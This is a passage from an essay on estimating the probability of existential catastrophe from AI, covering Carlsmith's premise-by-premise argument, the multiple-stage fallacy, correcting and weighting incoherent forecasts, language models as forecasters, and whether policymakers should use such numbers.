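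Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which gives 4.6%. This version doesn't require strong incentives, so it covers every future in which all six original premises are true, and its probability should be at least the original 5.1%. The shortfall is small and probably due to rounding, since changing the 20% to 23% would remove it. Carlsmith tried to make his numbers consistent, so their near agreement isn't independent support for 5%.

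### Comparing products with overall estimates

Nine earlier reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave probabilities for all six premises and an overall estimate. The products of their premise probabilities range from 0.00002% to 44%. For eight of the nine, the product is within a percentage point of the overall estimate, but this is weak evidence that their intuitions were coherent, because most of them probably calculated the overall estimate by multiplying.

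The exception is Daniel Kokotajlo, whose probabilities for the six premises multiply to 44% but whose overall estimate was 65%. A simple explanation is that he didn't trust the product, since he raised the worry in his review that multiplying many steps gives answers that are too low. The extra 21 points could instead come from catastrophes that don't meet all six premises, but many futures would have to end that way. He gave a 23% chance that nobody would be able to build such systems by 2070. If those futures are safe, catastrophe would have to occur in almost two-thirds of the futures in which people can build the systems but a later premise fails.

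The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to 0.2%, while their median for all six being true was 1%. Each forecaster could still have been coherent, because the product of medians can differ from the median of products. Suppose three people judge two steps and answer 10% and 10%, 10% and 90%, and 90% and 10%. The median for each step is 10%, so the medians multiply to 1%, but the individual products are 1%, 9% and 9%, with a median of 9%. More superforecasters also joined during the project, so the medians for different questions may come from partly different people.

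However, one person who gave all seven answers would be contradicting themselves. To keep the 1% and the other premises unchanged, they would have to raise the fifth premise, the chance of permanent disempowerment, from 5% to 24%.

The superforecasters answered a separate pair of questions about AGI, giving it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of getting out of control and causing an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, which is compatible with 1% by 2070 if more than half of the danger comes after 2070. Their 40% for AGI is also compatible with 80% for Carlsmith's kind of system because the definitions differ, though Carlsmith questions whether they differ enough to justify such a large gap.

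Even if the products are unreliable, the steps help locate the disagreement. Carlsmith and the superforecasters give similar probabilities, 13.5% and 10.4%, to power-seeking AI doing more than $1 trillion of damage. Given such damage, Carlsmith's figures imply a 38% chance of existential catastrophe and the superforecasters' imply 2%. Part of this difference is ethical rather than predictive. The last premise is that a future under the AI systems' control would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith considers largely an ethical question.

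### Why routes raise a total and steps lower it

An event that needs six steps, each with an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, has a probability of only 26%:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.26.

If a catastrophe requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance of catastrophe is 26%. The same numbers can also make a catastrophe look likely. If humanity survives only by avoiding six separate routes to disaster, and has an 80% chance of avoiding each one after avoiding the earlier ones, the chance of survival is 26% and the chance of catastrophe is 74%. Both calculations are correct, but they give different results because the first assumes that all six things must go wrong, while the second assumes that any one of them is enough.

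People's errors tend to make the total too high when they add the probabilities of separate routes, and too low when they multiply the probabilities of required steps. The unpacking effect inflates the sum of separate routes, and people also tend to avoid extreme probabilities. If someone believes that six mutually exclusive routes have a 1% chance each but answers 3% for each, the total rises from 6% to 18%. If they believe that six required steps have a 95% chance each but answer 90%, the total falls from 74% to 53%.

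*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that slightly overestimating the probability of each route in a long list can make almost any event seem likely. It notes that people seldom add up such a list explicitly and are more likely to say that an event could happen in many ways, which hides the overestimate.

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers thought he should have broken down the conditions for survival instead of those for catastrophe. Eli Lifland argues in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that asking what must happen for a catastrophe may bias people towards low estimates. He would rather ask what must happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. Nate Soares of MIRI likewise thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. He regrouped the argument into three steps with probabilities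 of 85%, 95% and 95%. Their product is about 77%, which AI Impacts lists as his estimate.

Soares's figure is fifteen times Carlsmith's mostly because the two men believe different things about AI. Soares's grouping alone doesn't explain the difference, since Carlsmith's own three-premise version still gave about 5%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), advises against estimating probabilities from long chains of steps. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump about a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at about 75%.

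Yudkowsky's first objection is that people don't properly assume the earlier steps have happened when they judge a later one. For example, a candidate who has survived four difficult stages is probably stronger than he seemed at the start. Suppose that six steps each have a 95% chance in half of all possible futures and a 65% chance in the other half. Each step then has an 80% chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives a 26% chance that all six happen. The right answer is 41%, because a future in which the first few steps happen is probably one where each step has a 95% chance. If the first five steps have happened, the sixth has a 91% chance.

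Conditioning on earlier steps can also lower the probability of a later one. A trillion-dollar accident might frighten governments into controlling AI, in which case estimating the later step without considering the earlier ones would make the product too high.

His second objection is that the event may happen by other routes. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives the example of Silver's last stage, winning a fight at the party convention. Trump avoided that fight by winning enough delegates beforehand. The third objection is that people tend to give each step a middling probability, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding enough steps. Yudkowsky adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to do this.

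The Trump example is weaker than it looks. Even according to Arbital's article, a low estimate in August might have been reasonable. The markets' 75% in March reflected months of news as well as the fact that Trump had passed four stages. Even if Silver had used 75% for the last two stages together, his product would have risen only from 1.6% to 4.7%.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities already assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and that he had left out other routes because they seemed much less likely. He wanted to see more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter pointed out that it is hard to estimate a step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps went well. Kaufman's figures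 gave only about a 3% chance that freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the reason might be that cryonics had become popular and successful, which would also make revival more likely.

Carlsmith accepts that the objections could apply to his report, but replies that a short argument can make it hard to see how many things have to happen. He adds that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some events do require many steps. Multiplying conditional probabilities also gives the correct result when the probabilities themselves are correct.

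The preference for middling probabilities probably did little to lower Carlsmith's answer, because he puts two of his six premises at 40%, and a pull towards 50% would have raised those. In Costello and Watts's model of random error, with an error rate of 5%, removing the noise from all six premises would change his product only from 5.1% to 5.6%. Failing to condition each premise properly on the earlier ones could matter much more. Missing routes could too, although Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two is meant to cover those that involve power-seeking AI.

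### Using a direct estimate as a check

A person can check a product by estimating the probability of the same event directly, preferably before seeing the steps. If the two estimates differ by more than rounding allows, at least one is wrong. It may be the direct estimate, which can come from a vague impression that overlooks a necessary step. Agreement means little if the person multiplied first and then adjusted the direct estimate to match.

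A direct question about total risk often covers more routes to catastrophe than a step-by-step argument does, so it should get the higher probability. Lifland's probabilities for Carlsmith's premises multiply to 30%, and he put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. This leaves 5 to 10 percentage points for AI catastrophes outside Carlsmith's argument, and he can judge whether that seems right. Missing routes could not have explained a direct answer of 20%, because they can only raise the total.

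Good Judgment asked each superforecaster whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. This compares answers from the same person, which comparing the medians of 0.2% and 1% does not. But Good Judgment asked the question at the end of the survey, after the forecasters had worked through the premises, and mentioned that multiplying steps might bias answers downwards. A cleaner test would ask a random half of the forecasters for a direct estimate before they worked through the premises, without mentioning the bias.

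## Whether correcting incoherent estimates makes them more accurate

When a person's route probabilities don't add up to their stated total, an analyst can ask them to think again or can adjust the numbers without consulting them. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on questions whose answers they already knew. Adjusting the numbers usually reduces the average error, but there are good reasons to expect a smaller benefit for estimates of AI risk.

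### The smallest change that makes the numbers fit

Suppose Clara estimates how likely each of three routes is to be the final cause of human extinction from AI. She gives 6% to misuse, 5% to war and 4% to loss of control, and thinks no other route is possible. These add up to 15%, but her stated total is 10%.

The standard correction looks for the coherent set of numbers closest to hers. It measures distance by squaring the change in each number, adding the squares and taking the square root. Squaring makes one large change cost more than several small ones, so the cheapest solution spreads the five-point gap equally over all four numbers. Each route falls by 1.25 points and the total rises by 1.25, which gives 4.75%, 3.75%, 2.75% and a total of 11.25%. With n routes, every number moves by

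(sum of the routes − total) / (n + 1).

This treats the total as exactly as reliable as each route. An analyst who trusts the total w times as much can multiply its squared change by w, and the total then moves only 1/w as far as each route does:

| Trust in the total | Misuse | War | Loss of control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 5% | 4% | 15% |
| The same as in each route | 4.75% | 3.75% | 2.75% | 11.25% |
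| Three times as much | 4.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| Complete | 4.33% | 3.33% | 2.33% | 10% |

The analyst can't tell from Clara's answers which row is right. The total is more reliable if thinking about the routes one at a time made her exaggerate their probabilities, but the route estimates are more reliable if she forgot about war when she gave the total.

The result also depends on how finely Clara divides the routes. If she had split each one into two equal halves, the sum would still be 15%, but with equal trust in all seven numbers the corrected total would be only 10.7%. A route at 1% can't fall by 1.25 points, so the correction sets it to zero and moves the other numbers further. She would then be certain that a danger she considered possible cannot happen. Shrinking all the routes by the same proportion would keep that route above zero.

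### A guaranteed but small improvement

*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set would score better whatever happens. This holds for a wide class of scoring methods, including squared error, which penalizes each forecast by the square of its distance from the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't).

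The correction reduces the sum of Clara's four squared errors by 0.000625 in every case. If AI never causes extinction, the sum falls from 0.0177 to 0.0171. If misuse of AI does cause extinction, it falls from 1.6977 to 1.6971. The reduction equals the sum of the squared changes to her four estimates.

The guarantee applies to the combined error of the four numbers, not to the error of each one. If extinction never happens, the correction made Clara's total less accurate by raising it from 10% to 11.25%, and only the lower route figures made up for that. A government that cares only about the total has no guarantee that the correction will improve it. An analyst who trusts the total more than the routes has no guarantee either, unless they also give the total more weight when measuring the error. If Clara's routes could overlap, her original numbers may already have been coherent, and the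 correction could make them less accurate.

### A test on intelligence analysts

Correcting people's answers can improve accuracy much more when the answers are badly incoherent. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a puzzle about a man who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in it. This was enough information to calculate the correct probabilities. The analysts' probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but the average total was about 165%.

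Correcting each analyst's answers reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced the error to 9 points.

But Mandel and colleagues also tried the correction on random numbers, and the average error of those numbers fell by about the same proportion, from 33 points to 21. The correction works so well here because it adds the fact that the man certainly belongs to one of the four tribes. Nobody has a fact like that about AI risk. Clara's total is also a guess, so correcting her numbers only produces a compromise between guesses.

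### Listening more to coherent people

Incoherence can also help to decide whose estimates deserve the most weight. Researchers measure how far each person's answers are from the nearest coherent set and then calculate a weighted average for the group. One common formula is

weight = e^(−β × distance),

where a larger β penalises incoherence more. Mandel and colleagues set β to 5. An analyst who gave all four tribes 50% would be at a distance of 0.5 and would count for only 8% as much as a perfectly coherent one.

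*Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (Karvetski, Olson and colleagues, 2013) combined this kind of weighting with the correction and improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average. In that study, 58 psychology students judged related statements on 60 topics, for example that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. *The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed these answers with a different measure of error and found that weighting reduced it by up to 21.4%. In a second set of experiments, 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two species of turtle from statistics they had been given, and weighting reduced the error by up to 38.0%. The 21.4% and 38.0% figures come from the most successful of many combinations of formula, β and group size, so anyone who has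 to choose a method in advance should expect a smaller reduction.

Other tests of weighting gave mixed results. Weighting improved accuracy in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, a study of nearly half a million estimates about the 2008 American presidential election. Among the British analysts, it did slightly worse than a simple average of the corrected answers. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* found that the correction always helped, but weighting helped less on questions unrelated to the ones used to set the weights.

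The general link between people's coherence and their accuracy is also less certain than these figures suggest. Several studies between 1987 and 1994 found no consistent link. Collins and colleagues attribute this to small samples and poorly matched measures, and cite later work that did find one, including evidence that superforecasters are more coherent than other forecasters.

### Why the results may not carry over to AI risk

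Someone who knows that Armstrong was first on the moon will answer 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for one or the other. These answers are coherent even if the person has never heard of the addition rule. Weighting by coherence worked better when the related statements were far apart in the questionnaire, probably because people who were guessing forgot their earlier answers, while people who knew the answer didn't need to remember theirs. Coherence was a sign of knowledge on these questions, but nobody knows in this way whether AI will cause human extinction, so coherence can't identify people who know the answer.

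The turtle experiments are different because the same skill makes answers both coherent and correct. Collins and colleagues think real forecasting needs both knowledge and this kind of skill. Skill with probabilities probably helps someone combine estimates of separate steps towards a catastrophe, but they need knowledge of the subject to make those estimates.

Weighting by coherence can also give more influence to people who haven't thought about the question. Four people in the turtle experiments answered 50% to everything, which was coherent but wrong by about 25 points on average. With strict weighting, they had so much influence that adding more people sometimes made the group less accurate. In a survey on extinction, answering zero to everything would also be coherent, so the five superforecasters who gave extinction a probability of exactly zero would get full weight if they also gave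 zero to every cause.

The usual measure of distance is also tiny when the contradictory probabilities are small. Suppose someone gives three exclusive routes probabilities that sum to 0.5%, but puts the total probability at 0.1%. The sum is five times the total, but the distance is only 0.002, so with β at 5 this person keeps 99% of their weight.

Researchers could learn more from tests with rare events. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest that forecasters practise judging probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds. Because a simulation can run thousands of times, researchers could check whether the correction improves estimates of such small probabilities, though they would not learn whether people who do well in the simulation also understand the real risks from AI.

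### Designing questions to prevent contradictions

A survey can instead try to get coherent answers from the start. The simplest way is to make people divide 100% among a list of outcomes, as Grace's team did in its question about the long-run effects of AI. But this strengthens people's tendency to give each outcome an equal share. If the list has four routes to extinction and one option for survival, an equal split puts extinction at 80%. The format also hides incoherent beliefs, because it forces everyone's answers to add up to 100%.

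Another way is to show people their own contradictions. A survey website could tell Clara that her routes add up to 15% and ask her to change something. She may know that she forgot about war when she gave the total, which nobody could work out from her numbers with a formula. But she may also change whichever figure is easiest, or adjust her later answers to fit the first one. Her coherence would then be weak evidence of her knowledge, just as weighting worked less well when the students saw related statements one after another. Organisers can avoid losing this evidence by saving her first answers before showing her the contradiction.

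The order of the questions also matters. People who judge the routes first are less likely to overlook one when they give the total, but the vivid details may push the total too high. Asking for the total first avoids this, but people may then forget a route or adjust their route estimates to fit a hasty total. Asking for the parts first does not make them add up to the total. The British analysts judged how likely the man was to come from each of the four tribes and then, on the same page, from the two friendly tribes or the two hostile ones. Their answers for the four tribes still added up to more than their answers for the two pairs, by an average of 56 points in one group and 82 in the other. Mandel and colleagues did not try the reverse order. A survey could measure the effect of order by asking a random half of its respondents for the total first.

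The group with the larger excess had just learned Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method in which analysts rate each piece of evidence against each hypothesis. American and British intelligence agencies recommend it to reduce bias. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the method made the analysts more coherent or more accurate.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. Experts use the IDEA protocol, a version of the Delphi method, to give a most likely value and a range for each quantity. A computer then repeatedly draws values from these ranges and combines them to estimate the overall risk.

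The overall figure must be consistent with the parts, because the computer calculates it from them. The ranges also show the experts' uncertainty, which a single number would hide. But the organisers have no direct estimate to check the overall figure against unless they ask for one before the experts see the steps. The method also covers only the scenarios the organisers choose to model.

### Language models as forecasters

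Few people are experts in both AI and a particular danger such as cyberattacks, so Murray and colleagues are also exploring the use of language models to make estimates. They first compared the models' answers with those of human experts. A model's contradictions are much easier to study than a person's because a model can answer thousands of questions in separate conversations without remembering its earlier answers.

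Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability, the rule that links conditional estimates to a total. In one puzzle, a newspaper of unknown reliability reports that a textile plant will stay open. From the records supplied, there is a 25.8% chance that the newspaper is careful. The chance that the plant will close is 11.4% if the newspaper is careful and 37.4% if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

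0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%.

Each model estimated the overall chance and its parts in separate conversations. For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the direct estimate of the overall chance differed from the one calculated from the parts by less than two percentage points on average. Other models were less coherent. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial inconsistencies that persisted across three wordings of the questions, so these were not just random noise that asking again and averaging would remove.

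Within every model, larger inconsistencies went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. This is partly arithmetic, since two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The inconsistency is still useful because an analyst can see it without knowing the right answer, but can't tell from it which answer to trust. When the two were far apart, the calculated answer was the better one 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash and only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. An analyst correcting a model's estimates of AI risk would first have to find out how far to trust that model's totals, because applying one rule to every model could easily make the estimates worse.

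Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measured incoherence using the bets that Ramsey and de Finetti had described. They asked 15 models about the next day's share prices and calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting at the models' odds. In one case, a model gave a 40.00% chance to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. A gambler who backs the first two and bets the same amount against the third is guaranteed a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

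The results depended heavily on the prompt. In tests on GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks from the user could make the answers about ten times as incoherent. Two of the most harmful remarks were that the user felt optimistic and that their gut feeling was about 70%. Adding a real news headline about the company also increased incoherence. Putting all 14 related questions in one prompt almost eliminated it.

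If language models replace an expert panel and are asked about misuse, war and loss of control in separate conversations, the sum of their estimates may depend on whether a prompt mentions a recent incident or is worded anxiously. Putting all the questions in one prompt would probably make the answers consistent, but not necessarily accurate. A safer procedure would be to ask for the route-level probabilities and the total separately, treat large mismatches as a warning, and compare the results with answers to a single combined prompt. Neither study asked about catastrophes, so it is unknown how coherent the models would be on that subject.

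### Whether policymakers should use the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their main reasons are that forecasters have no comparable past events to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so they can rely only on personal judgment. Estimates of other rare dangers have the same problem. Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, report that numerical estimates of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack "vary wildly".

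Defenders of rough numbers reply that the alternative is usually vague words. Dhami, Mandel and colleagues say in *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science* that intelligence agencies rely on ineffective verbal probabilities and should explore using numbers wherever feasible. Murray and colleagues add that numbers are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase the damage from cyberattacks tenfold and nothing changes, its makers know they have to revise it, whereas a prediction that damage will increase "significantly" could be defended after almost any result. This argument is stronger for cyberattacks, which happen every year, than for extinction.

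The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act already calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate the models' risks using "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on what those methods are.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends very little on incoherence. Even if every expert's estimates were coherent, there would still be no past extinctions to count, and most of the disagreement in Clarke's survey about whether the total risk is closer to 0.1% or 100% would remain. Incoherent estimates can't all be right, but an estimate can be wrong by a few percentage points and still be useful. A government that would act on any risk above 1% would make the same decision whether it put Clara's total at 10%, 11.25% or 15%.

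The surveys of American graduates support their case much better, because a new answer format and a list of examples lowered the median estimate for extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million. That government would act on the first figure but not the second. The least-squares correction can't help it choose between them, because both sets of medians are already consistent.
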